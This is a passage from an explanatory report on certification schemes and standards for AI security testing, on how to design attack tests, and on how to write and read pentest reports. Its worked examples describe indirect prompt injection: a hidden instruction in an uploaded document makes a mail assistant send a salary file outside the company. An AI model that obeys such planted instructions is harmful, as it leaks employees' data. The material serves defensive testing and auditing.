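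Microsoft took four or five months to repair each of two flaws, EchoLeak and Reprompt, although only one was in a certified product. If certification mainly helps a company act on what testers find, repair times are a sensible measure of its benefit. But two flaws at one company, which may well have been handled by the same security staff, are too little evidence to show whether certification speeds up repairs.

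Counting published flaws would not settle it either, because researchers don't examine all products equally. They prefer products that many people use, and the companies that make those are also the ones most likely to pay for a certificate. Suppose there are 40 certified products and 400 uncertified ones. Researchers examine 30 of the certified products and find flaws in 15, then examine 40 of the uncertified ones and find flaws in 20. These numbers are invented:

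- Among all products, 37.5% of the certified ones have a published flaw (15 of 40), against 5% of the uncertified ones (20 of 400).
- Among the products that somebody examined, the rate is 50% in both groups.

The difference in the first comparison comes only from how much attention the products received. A critic of certification could misread it as showing that certified products are more than seven times as likely to have a flaw, and a vendor with an obscure product could mistake the absence of published flaws for evidence of security. Even the second comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers tend to choose products they expect they can break.

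### Evidence from older security standards

Organisations have been complying with ordinary security standards for much longer than with AI standards, and researchers and insurers have had time to study some of the results. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues read three American standards line by line, looking for security problems that would remain even if an organisation complied perfectly. The standards covered federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid.

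The older study found 148 problems. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of them, confirming that 36 existed in their own organisations and judging that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. They therefore supported 46 of the 49 (94%), but the 99 they did not assess depend on the researchers' reading alone. The older study is considerably more convincing than Madhavan and colleagues' audit of the AI RMF, because the industry experts in that audit did not confirm its findings inside their own systems.

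*Compliance Cautions* cannot show whether compliance helps. It looked for what the standards miss, so it did not count the attacks they prevent, and it had no comparison group of non-compliant organisations. An organisation could have every one of the confirmed problems and still be much safer than it was before it complied.

The evidence for Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the British government, is more favourable. The scheme requires five technical measures: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malware and prompt software updates. It is fairly specific about them, for instance giving organisations 14 days to install updates that fix serious flaws. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire, and at the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also carries out technical tests.

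In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such, Ciholas and colleagues considered 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. They judged that the scheme's controls would fully or partly mitigate nearly all of them in the networks of small and medium-sized companies. This is direct evidence that the controls work against common attacks. It is much weaker evidence that they work against an attacker who spends a week studying one company, and it doesn't show whether certified companies keep the controls in place after the assessment.

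The British government also cites insurance data, according to which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims. Claims are a good measure in some respects, because they involve financial losses and insurers have a reason to check them. But the organisations chose whether to get certified, and those that did may differ from the rest in size, line of business and attitude to risk.

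An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose certification has no effect at all, and each year 1% of small firms and 10% of large firms make a claim. If 95% of the certified firms are small, but only 20% of the uncertified ones are, the expected claim rates are:

certified: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

uncertified: 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

The certified firms in this example would make 82% fewer claims without being any better protected. The real groups may be much more alike, and a 92% difference would probably not disappear altogether after a fair adjustment. Still, a reader needs to know how the insurer matched the two groups before treating the 92% as the effect of the certificate. The scheme also gives free cyber insurance to many small British organisations that certify. If the comparison includes them, some of its policyholders never decided that they needed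 insurance, and a few may have forgotten they have it.

HITRUST, an American organisation that sells security certification, publishes a higher number with less explanation. It advertises a "99.62% breach-free rate" among the environments it has certified, so about 4 in every 1,000 had a breach. The figure appears at the foot of an article promoting its AI security certification. HITRUST doesn't state there what period the figure covers, what counts as a breach or how it learns of one. It also doesn't state how many of these environments hold the AI certification, so the figure may come almost entirely from systems without any AI.

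The more important omission is a comparison group. If 1% of similar uncertified environments had a breach over the same period, the certified ones would have a breach rate 62% lower. If 0.4% did, the rate would be only 5% lower. The figure also covers only certified environments, so a breach through an uncertified part of a company would not change it. A company that can pass a demanding assessment probably had good security before it applied. The figure falls far short of supporting HITRUST's claim that its programme is "the only certification proven to work".

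These results are also hard to apply to ISO/IEC 42001. Cyber Essentials requires specific measures, and it is clear why installing updates within 14 days would stop an attack on an old flaw. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how to treat prompt injection. If the Cyber Essentials findings hold up, they are mainly a reason to require particular technical measures.

### The study that is missing

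No published study seems to have compared how well organisations with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate withstand attacks. There doesn't appear to be a similar study for the AI RMF either. It would be harder to do, because a researcher would have to decide which organisations really follow the framework, rather than check which ones hold a certificate.

The simplest useful study would compare attacks on certified and uncertified products. Researchers would pair each certified product with an uncertified one that has a similar purpose, number of users, underlying model and set of permissions. They would include a certified product only if the certificate's scope statement clearly covered it. The same testers, without knowing which products were certified, would then attack every product with the same goals and the same amount of time, adapting their attacks as they went.

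The number of products depends on how large a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. A standard approximation for each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of products that the testers break in the two groups. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If testers could break 60% of uncertified products and 40% of certified ones, the study would need about 94 products in each group. At a week per product, the testing would take 188 weeks of skilled work, which is expensive, but a government or a large insurer could afford it.

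A study that counted real breaches would need far more organisations. If 1% of uncertified organisations and 0.5% of certified ones had a breach in a year, the same formula gives nearly 4,700 in each group. Many breaches also never become public.

Matching cannot remove every difference between companies that choose certification and those that don't. A government programme or large customer that planned to pay for its suppliers' certification could deal with this by randomly choosing half of them to start at once and the other half to start two years later. Testers would attack every supplier's product at the beginning, give all the suppliers their findings, and attack again after 18 months. Because the order was random, any large difference between the groups at the second test would probably come from the certification work.

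The second test should count old, unrepaired flaws separately from new ones. A management system is more likely to speed up repairs than to help a company anticipate an attack like EchoLeak. If so, certified suppliers would have fewer old flaws than uncertified suppliers but about as many new ones. A study that measured only whether the testers got in could miss that benefit.

A large company that already collects certificates and penetration test reports from its suppliers could make a rough first comparison from its own files. For each serious finding, it would need the date of the report, the date of a successful retest and whether the supplier's certificate covered the product. The suppliers' tests would differ in difficulty, so the number of findings would mean little, but the repair times could be informative even with a few dozen suppliers.

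## Choosing a standard that requires attack testing

Several schemes now go beyond ISO/IEC 42001 and require or recommend attacks on the AI system itself. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, goes furthest, requiring someone from outside the company to attack the agent at least every three months. But its main testing requirements don't set an attack success rate at which an agent fails or a minimum effort for testers, so a buyer still needs to find out how much effort the testers made.

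### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Its certificate covers a particular AI agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around the agent. The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 accompanies the company's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

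B001 and D004 are the requirements that matter most for security. B001 calls for a programme of adversarial testing, and its controls specify tests at least quarterly, such as red teaming, prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls. D004 requires outside experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent's tools will carry out unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. This covers the tools a model can operate, which NIST's red-teaming list omits.

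AIUC illustrates the requirements with an unauthorised refund, the main risk for the retailer's support assistant. The developer restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the rate or value of its transactions and logs every call. An outside tester then tries to trigger actions the agent should not take. Human approval for sensitive actions is supplemental, so the developer may leave it out, and a certified agent could still pay refunds without any employee seeing them.

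Neither B001 nor D004 sets a maximum attack success rate, so if testers obtained false refunds in 3% of attempts, these requirements alone would not determine whether the agent should fail. In AIUC's illustration, the report records the acceptance criteria, and the organisation using the agent decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

According to Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the client close them and then attack the agent. An auditor from another firm then examines the evidence. Sensiba (2026), an accountancy firm that performs these audits, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and so examines the system more directly than most ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*,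 the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the quarterly tests continue.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The maker of a mail assistant could submit a version with no connection to the document store. A customer whose contractors upload files to that store would then be relying on a test that omitted one route of attack. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

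### Who checks AIUC

Zeltser is more concerned that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and sells insurance for the certified agents. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's help with closing gaps adds to the problem, because AIUC then certifies agents that its own staff helped to prepare. This breaks no rule, since the ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not apply to a private scheme for agents.

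AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because a claim against a certified agent would cost them money. If AIUC bears the losses itself, this is a better safeguard than most certification bodies can offer. A company that only earned commission for arranging cover with another insurer would lose much less from a bad certificate. Before relying on the founders' argument, buyers should ask who pays the claims and what the policy excludes.

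Accreditation also means less for AIUC's standard than for ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November 2026 after AIUC observed it auditing Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. AIUC therefore checked Sensiba's work, but nobody outside the scheme appears to check AIUC's attack tests in a similar way.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, has given AIUC-1 more standing. In October 2026, it began offering a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports. Accountants' independence rules may make the audit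 more reliable, but they would not make the attack tests more reliable if AIUC continued to run those itself.

### HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance

HITRUST sells its AI security certification as an addition to its general security assessments. The certification has two versions: "ai1", which an organisation adds to one of the two lighter assessments, and "ai2", which it adds to the most demanding one. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the assessment. The kind of system determines which of up to 44 AI requirements apply.

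The specification lists "security evaluations such as AI red teaming" as a topic under threat management, but most of the assessment concerns controls. For example, organisations that produce machine-learning models must evaluate at least every six months whether they need further measures, such as adversarial training, against evasion and poisoning. They must document each evaluation and implement any measures they decide are necessary. An organisation could meet most of this requirement by recording twice a year that its existing measures are enough, without testing them with an evasion attack.

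HITRUST also advertises "independent testing", which in context means that an outside assessor tests whether the organisation has implemented its controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work. A buyer could easily think it means that someone tested the model by attacking it.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit known for its guidance on cloud computing, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for organisations that build, host or use AI. Under the matrix, auditors of companies that provide AI applications should look for records of "red teaming or penetration testing" by independent specialists. Because of the "or", a conventional test of the company's login page would produce such a record. Separate guidance calls for adversarial testing "where applicable". Independent audits should take place at least once a year, but that interval doesn't apply to attack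 testing.

STAR for AI is the CSA's public registry for organisations that use the matrix. When the CSA launched it in 2025, an organisation could reach the first level by publishing its own answers to a questionnaire. The second level required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire scored by the CSA's automated tool, so a company could reach it without anyone attacking its system. The registry does let customers read a supplier's answers without asking for them. A supplier that publicly claims to commission red-team exercises will also find it awkward to refuse when a customer asks for the dates.

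### OWASP's standard and testing guide

OWASP has written two free documents that are useful for planning an attack test, but it does not certify anyone against them. The AI Security Verification Standard is modelled on OWASP's older standard for web applications and sets requirements that a developer or tester can check, at three levels of rigour. Drafts from 2025 required running a set of jailbreak and red-team prompts at every model release. This catches changes that a quarterly test would miss, but the prompts could be the same each time.

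OWASP's AI Testing Guide, released in November 2025, contains procedures for testing applications, models, infrastructure and data. It has separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection, so a tester who follows it is unlikely to overlook malicious instructions hidden in an email. If a seller describes a product as "OWASP tested", the buyer should ask which tests the seller ran, because the claim could mean that the seller ran one procedure or all of them.

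| Question | AIUC-1 | HITRUST AI certification | AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | OWASP's standard and guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is attack testing mandatory? | Yes | It is a listed topic, but the requirements vary with the system | No: auditors look for records of it, and guidance recommends it "where applicable" | Only if a contract or company policy makes it so |
| Who attacks the system? | AIUC | The organisation or testers it hires | Preferably independent specialists | Anyone, including the developer |
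| How often? | At least every three months | Not established for red teaming | No set interval for attacks | At every model release, in the 2025 drafts |
| Which attacks? | Examples include prompt injection, jailbreaks and malicious tool calls | Depends on the threats to the system; one requirement names evasion and poisoning | Left to the assessor | A published list of tests |
| Is there a pass threshold? | No maximum attack success rate in B001 or D004 | For the implementation of controls, not for attacks | None for attacks | The user sets it |
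| What does the buyer see? | The certificate, and reports that the vendor agrees to share | The certificate, and results that the organisation can share electronically | Questionnaire answers in a public registry | Whatever the developer or tester shares |

For the company with the mail assistant, AIUC-1 is the only one of these certificates that would by itself show that someone had recently attacked the agent. If the company wants a better test and no customer is asking for a certificate, it could spend the same money on skilled testers and give them the OWASP guide as a starting point. Sigman suggests that organisations with mature AI governance start with ISO/IEC 42001 and those with stronger technical safeguards start with AIUC-1. That order makes the first audit easier, but a company worried about attacks has more to gain from starting with the standard that covers its weaker area.

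### The formal standards

Of the four formal standards most relevant to AI security testing, ETSI EN 304 223 is the furthest along. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology, issued it around the end of 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life and grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and the organisations that operate it must test it before deployment. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills but does not require them, and it does not specify the test method or the acceptable result. An assessor can cite this standard, but not ISO/IEC 42001, to show that testing is normally expected.

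ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems. ISO and IEC circulated a draft for a vote in 2025. Because it is guidance, an organisation will not be able to be certified against it, as it can against ISO/IEC 42001, and any certificate a seller offers is probably not genuine. It will mainly help organisations complete the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on testing AI, and its planned part 7 deals with red teaming. Part 7 could be the most useful of the ISO documents for a buyer if it specifies what a red-team exercise must include. A certification scheme could then cite it instead of listing its own examples.

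CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are writing prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The standard is meant to support Article 15 of the AI Act, under which high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. The Act calls for measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality, so the standard has to supply most of the detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the Act's legal terms to those of machine-learning research. Without that connection, a developer could meet the legal wording with a measure that researchers already know how to defeat.

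Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A certificate of conformity with prEN 18282 is not worth paying extra for before those deadlines, because the text may change. Many companies will not need one. For example, an assistant that only summarises and answers ordinary mail is probably not high-risk, though one that sorts job applications could be.

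### Eleven projects and their owners

These schemes and standards, together with NIST's unfinished profile and overlays, make eleven overlapping projects, counting the CSA's matrix and registry as one and OWASP's two documents separately. A vendor could spend most of its security budget showing the same access rules to different assessors. Sensiba recommends pursuing several certificates in parallel to save effort on the controls they share, mainly in governance and data security. This does save effort, but the shared controls are the ones ISO/IEC 42001 already covers reasonably well. Attack tests are harder to reuse because each scheme can require different attacks.

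Some organisations also have more than one role. Schellman (2026) names the CSA and MITRE among those that helped to develop AIUC-1, although the CSA has its own scheme. Schellman was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 and also audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The automation company UiPath holds an AIUC-1 certificate and is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to the standard. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, announced that its agents had gained the certificate, and AIUC's co-founder said in the same release that Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits.

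A vendor has little reason to propose a test that its own product would fail, and an audit firm gains whenever customers believe they need another certificate. None of this proves that anyone lowered the requirements, and a standard written without the people who build agents would probably be worse, because they know where agents fail. AIUC discloses its interest in selling third-party assurance and says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

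OWASP has the least to gain from any particular customer because it sells no certificate, though the volunteers who write its documents may work for companies that sell tests. HITRUST sells its certification and the software for managing the assessment. ISO and IEC earn money from copies of their standards, while ETSI gives its standards away. These interests are a reason to read a scheme's requirements before its marketing, but they don't help much in predicting which scheme would find the most flaws.

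### When vendors train for the test

A mandatory test gives vendors a reason to prepare for it. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page promoting a free testing tool, offers 209 security tests matched to the standard and a paid readiness assessment. Preparation can be valuable because vendors can find flaws before the official test. It becomes a problem when a vendor filters the wording of those 209 attacks but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. The earlier experiments with fixed and adaptive attacks showed that a good score on a known set of tests can mean little.

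AIUC draws on thousands of scenarios based on real incidents, and a set that large is harder to memorise than a set of 209. But a vendor sees its results every quarter and will fix what failed. After a year, its agent may resist nearly every scenario in the set because of repairs that don't protect it against a new attack.

Required tests can also lag behind new attacks. B001 suggests that organisations draw on the 2023 edition of NIST's attack catalogue, although NIST had published the 2025 edition sixteen months before the July 2026 release of AIUC-1. B001 cites the older edition only as an example, and AIUC cites the newer one elsewhere in its response. Still, this happened in a standard that its owner reviews every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Formal standards take much longer to revise, and any list of attacks in them will go out of date sooner than the rest of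 the text.

Changes to the agent can be a bigger problem than changes to the attacks. If the mail assistant's developers switch to a new model the day after a quarterly test, staff could use the updated assistant for almost three months before AIUC attacks it. AIUC-1 requires internal testing before significant changes, which covers part of this gap. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a new model, tool or permission should trigger a targeted reassessment. That rule is better than testing on a schedule alone, and a customer can put it in a contract.

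The depth of testing can differ even within one scheme. UiPath and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, can display the same certificate, but UiPath's agents went through more than 2,000 technical evaluations, while ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Spread evenly, ElevenLabs' tests would come to about 417 per category. UiPath's covered at least three products, so an even spread over three products and the same 14 categories would give about 48 tests for each combination of product and category. If no attack succeeded and the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.7% with 417 attempts and 6% with 48. The real tests were probably spread less evenly, and some concerned errors rather than attacks.

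### Making the required test harder to game

The usual remedy for memorised attacks is to replace part of the test set regularly, but this works only if the tester reports results for the new attacks separately. Suppose a scheme uses 1,000 attacks and replaces 200 of them each quarter, and a vendor has trained its agent to resist all 800 old ones. If 80 of the 200 new attacks succeed, the overall attack success rate is 8%, which looks like a modest weakness. The rate among the new attacks is 40%, which is much closer to what an attacker with an original idea would achieve. The replacements should also include new kinds of attack, because rewording the old hidden instructions would not reveal that the agent can be attacked through its stored notes.

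Independent testers are less tempted than developers to choose easy attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes assessments that review how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply the assessor's own methods. A scheme that requires only the first kind would accept a careful audit of a weak test. The second kind costs more but can find problems the developer didn't test for.

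A certification scheme can use one tester or many. If AIUC tests every agent, vendors cannot shop for a lenient tester, and results should be easier to compare. But every certified agent may have the same untested weakness. AIUC warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If many firms do the testing, some will probably find weaknesses that others miss, but some will do as little as possible. A reasonable compromise would be to test every agent against a common set of attacks, so that results can be compared, and then have a different firm each year design a search for other weaknesses.

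That search needs a minimum level of effort, which is the most important thing missing from AIUC-1's testing requirements. The Common Criteria, an older certification scheme for IT products, offers a model. Its evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it takes. Products certified at higher levels must resist attackers with more of these. An AI scheme could require, for each scenario, several hundred attempts by a program that adapts to the agent's responses, followed by ten days' work by two named specialists who have read the documentation.

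The exact numbers would be somewhat arbitrary and would need regular revision. Longer searches did much better against Gemini 4 Argon, and a minimum that seems more than sufficient this year could be too low for the next attacking model. Testers competing on price would also tend to stop at the minimum. But a known minimum is much better than a requirement that an afternoon's work can satisfy, and buyers who want more testing can pay for it.

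UiPath's announcement gives the number of scenarios but not how many attacks succeeded, how many flaws the company repaired or whether the testers adapted their attacks. Those details would let customers tell a demanding test that found problems from an easy one that found none. Vendors now have little reason to volunteer them, because a competitor that publishes only its certificate will look more secure. A certification scheme could remove that disadvantage by requiring every certified vendor to publish the same details.

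Publishing the attacks themselves is riskier, because criminals could copy them and other vendors could train against them. B001 sensibly calls for organisations to restrict access to test records. The scheme could publish the totals immediately, release attacks after retiring them and let serious customers read the details under a confidentiality agreement. Until a scheme requires this, Zeltser advises asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest as well as the certificate. A vendor that has passed should be able to produce that evidence within a day or two.

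## Writing the report and judging one you receive

A firm that tests against a framework may write two reports. Failure-First, which tests AI systems and the infrastructure around them, delivers a technical report with steps for reproducing each flaw. In a separate compliance report, it gives each finding a status of "satisfied", "partial" or "gap" under provisions such as MEASURE 2.7 and control A.6.2.4. The same flaw can look urgent in the technical report and minor in the compliance report, so a reader who sees only one can easily misjudge it.

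### Vulnerabilities, nonconformities and accepted risks

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A nonconformity is an unmet requirement, whether of ISO/IEC 42001 or of the organisation's own procedures. An accepted risk is one that a manager with the necessary authority has decided to tolerate. The mail assistant from the earlier sections shows how one of these can be present without the others.

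| Situation | Vulnerability? | Nonconformity? | Accepted risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a document makes the assistant send out a file. The team followed its procedures, but nobody had thought of this attack | Yes | Probably not, unless the auditor thinks the team should have anticipated it | No |
| The team released a version without the test that its procedure requires. Testers later fail to break that version | None found | Yes | No |
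| The document attack works. A manager had read a full description of it and signed the entry in the risk register | Yes | Not if the risk is within the company's criteria | Yes |
| The document attack works. A manager had signed an entry that rated it "unlikely" because a fixed test suite found nothing | Yes | Possibly, if nobody now reassesses the risk | Only on paper |

NIST's online glossary defines *vulnerability* to also include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. Under that definition, the skipped test in the second row could be a vulnerability too if an attacker could exploit it, so a report should define the word.

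Accepting a risk does not make the attack harder, and the acceptance covers only what the manager knew. In the fourth row, the company should reassess the risk and ask the manager to decide again with the new success rate. It could also turn the first situation into a clear nonconformity by writing its pass criterion into its procedures. For example, if the procedure forbids releasing the assistant after a test in which a marked file left the company, a team that releases it anyway has broken a written rule.

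Auditors and testers also grade severity differently. An auditor would normally grade one skipped test as a minor nonconformity, even if it let through a flaw that exposes every salary in the company. Schellman's *What to Do When You Have an ISO-Related Nonconformities* (2022) sets a 30-day deadline for evidence of an immediate correction, whether the nonconformity is minor or major. For a major nonconformity, the client must show within 60 days that it has dealt with the root cause, but for a minor one it has until the next review, which could be a year away. A company that set its repair dates by the auditor's grade could leave the cause of a critical flaw in place for most of that year, so the tester's severity rating is a better basis for those dates.

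Testers can also exaggerate. Software Secured, a Canadian penetration testing firm, points out that making a model ignore a harmless formatting instruction is very different from gaining access to customer records. Counting both as successful prompt injections inflates a report with many findings that don't need fixing.

### One finding, written twice

Suppose the company hires testers, who use a contractor's account to upload a supplier guide to the shared document store. The guide contains a hidden instruction to send a marked salary file to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question, it reads the guide and sends the file. The details below are invented. A compliance report might present the finding like this:

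| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.7, security and resilience | Satisfied | The company commissioned an attack test and documented the results |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Satisfied | The team ran its documented checks before the last release |
| Clause 8.3, verifying risk treatments | Partial | The team had tested its filter on emails but not on documents |
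| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Gap | The operating plan does not cover the monitoring of outgoing mail |

A technical report on the same flaw would read very differently:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | A copy of the assistant with the model version, permissions, filter and mail rules that staff use |
| Access needed | A contractor's account that can upload documents. The testers could also read the assistant's logs, which a contractor could not |
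| Effort | Two testers for eight days, rewriting the document after each failure |
| Attempts | 120 document uploads, ten in each of 12 scenarios |
| Success rate | The mail log shows that the marked file left the company in 18 attempts (15%), across 5 scenarios. The first success was attempt 37 |
| Impact | A contractor could obtain any file that the employee using the assistant can open |
| Fix | The mail server holds messages to outside addresses until an employee approves them |

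A director who read only the first table would see two requirements satisfied, one partly satisfied and one gap, and might conclude that the assistant was reasonably secure. The table doesn't show that a file left the company or that a contractor could make this happen. The team could also get every requirement marked "satisfied" by testing the filter on a few old documents and adding monitoring to the operating plan, even though the assistant would still send the file.

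The second table shows the danger but not its cause, a mail permission that nobody has reviewed since installation. If the report goes only to the workplace team, its readers will be able to adjust the filter but not the mail rules. The company may also have given the same permission to other assistants, which the testers had no reason to examine.

Even published examples of the technical version can omit the success rate. WardenBot AI's *Sample artifact* includes a high-severity finding in which attacker-controlled content influenced a privileged lookup in a customer database. The findings table has columns for severity, affected asset and impact, but none for attempts. An engineer cannot tell from the table whether the attack worked every time or once in fifty, or how many times it would have to fail after a repair to show that the repair had worked.

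The company should keep one record for the flaw, starting with the attack result and followed by the requirements it affects. Each status should come with the method behind it. In *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, a NIST guide for organisations that handle sensitive government data, Ross and Pillitteri (2024) name three methods: examining documents and other objects, interviewing people, and testing. "Satisfied" after reading a procedure is a much weaker result than "satisfied" after attacking the system. A combined finding for the mail assistant could read:

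> A contractor can make the mail assistant send staff files outside the company. Two testers did this in 18 of 120 attempts over eight days. The assistant can write to any address without approval, and nobody has reviewed that permission since installation. The head of mail administration will add an approval rule by 15 March, and the testers will then attack again with new documents. We rated ISO/IEC 42001 clause 8.3 as partially met after examining records and testing the filter. We found a gap against control A.6.2.6 after examining the operating plan and interviewing the manager. For NIST's MEASURE 2.7, we examined the report and confirmed that the evaluation was documented, although the attack succeeded.

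The record then needs enough detail for someone to make the repair. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US health agency, tracks weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the people, technology and funding required, and the completion dates. For the mail assistant, the funding might only need to cover a few days of an administrator's time, but the plan should still name the administrator.

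### How reports mislead

Many reports leave out the information a reader needs to judge them. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues scored how much context 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise and three described their background. These scores measure disclosure, so a report with a low score could still describe an excellent test, but a reader couldn't tell.

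Commercial reports are harder to study because they are usually confidential. AppSec Labs' *Sample Web Application Penetration Test Report* (2026) is a 132-page report on a fictitious company, and the firm says it never publishes real client reports in any form. A buyer can use such a sample to check a firm's format, but not to judge how hard its testers try.

The most common fault in framework-aligned reports seems to be a "mapped to" table that readers mistake for a list of what was tested. A mapping only records that someone considered two items related. Failure-First's mapping covers only two AI RMF subcategories and one of the 38 Annex A controls. But the firm attaches a status to each finding, so a requirement with no findings may have no status, and a reader could take that for a pass. The report should list every requirement in scope with the number of attempts or the words "not tested"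 beside it.

Untested items can also turn into passes as people copy them from one document to another. Tagwercher's *Sample report* has a useful column showing how deeply the testers examined each category of attack. For data and model poisoning, the entry is "Light", followed by "no findings (out of scope for a 3-day review)". The part in brackets is honest, but it contradicts the rest of the row. A client who copied only "no findings" into a supplier questionnaire would report a clean result for something the testers had excluded. Ross and Pillitteri's rule prevents this by requiring assessors to choose between "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and to use the second when they have too little information to decide.

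A report on a model tested without its tools can understate or overstate the risk. Software Secured describes an assistant that should show users only their own organisation's records. The model refuses a request for another organisation's data, but the retrieval service behind it accepts a manipulated customer number and returns the records. A tester who read only the model's answers would have recorded a pass. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* treats a successful injection against a bare model and the same injection against a model behind a filter as different results. If the filter would have stopped the attack, the bare-model result overstates the danger to the finished product. The report has to state whether the testers attacked the bare model or the model behind its filter.

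Some findings are closed too early. The quickest way to close the salary-file finding would be to add the supplier guide's hidden sentence to the filter's list of blocked text. The original attack would then fail, and a tester who only repeated it would wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed. Schellman would call this a correction that doesn't address the root cause, and it keeps a nonconformity open until the client has provided evidence of having done both. The retest should use new wording, with enough attempts that a pass is unlikely to be chance. If the attack succeeds 15% of the time, ten independent attempts would all fail about 20% of the time even if nothing had been fixed.

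A report's issue date can mislead readers about which version of a system was tested. If the testers finish in June, the provider replaces the model in July, and the firm issues its report in August, the report is dated after the change but its results describe the old model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls for the exact model version tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether the results came from a version other than the one released. Both apply equally well to security tests. A product name is not enough to identify the version, because a provider can change the model and keep the name.

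*Evaluation Cards* also raises the issue of unreported evaluations. A supplier that commissioned four tests could show customers only the report with the best results, and that report might be entirely accurate. Customers can ask for a list of all the tests from the past year, even if the supplier will share only one report in full.

Automated tools have counting rules that are easy to overlook. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* explains that its tool runs each attack prompt several times but counts the prompt only once, however many times it succeeds. This is reasonable for finding out which prompts can work. But if a tool ran each prompt five times, a prompt that worked 10% of the time would have a 41% chance of being counted as a success, and would look the same as one that always worked. Anyone who read the result as a success rate per attempt could be badly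 wrong.

All of these problems are worse in an executive summary, which may be the only part that a customer or director reads. The summary template in Redfox Cybersecurity's *How to Write a Pentest Report for an AI Application* includes the test dates, the testers' level of access, the number of flaws at each severity and the worst finding. The writer should also list the parts of the system that nobody tested, because "no critical findings" means little if the testers didn't test the mail permissions. Software Secured warns against claiming that a penetration test makes a client compliant with ISO/IEC 42001, and suggests describing the test as technical evidence that supports the organisation's own evaluation of its risks and controls.

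### When to test again

Staufer and colleagues recommend that a report include obsolescence criteria, meaning the changes after which readers should stop relying on its findings. Their examples include substantial fine-tuning and changes to a system's components or use. Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 provides some support for this by requiring a new risk assessment when a significant change is planned or has happened. The organisation decides which changes are significant, so it should agree on a list with its testers before there is pressure to release.

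Software Secured's list of triggers includes new models, tools, data sources and privileges. For the mail assistant, they could work as follows:

| Change | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model behind its API | All the email and document attacks, then new ones adapted to the new version |
| New tool | The assistant can create calendar invitations | Whether an attacker can put confidential text in an invitation to an outsider |
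| New data source | The team connects the customer database | Instructions planted in customer records, and requests for records that the employee may not open |
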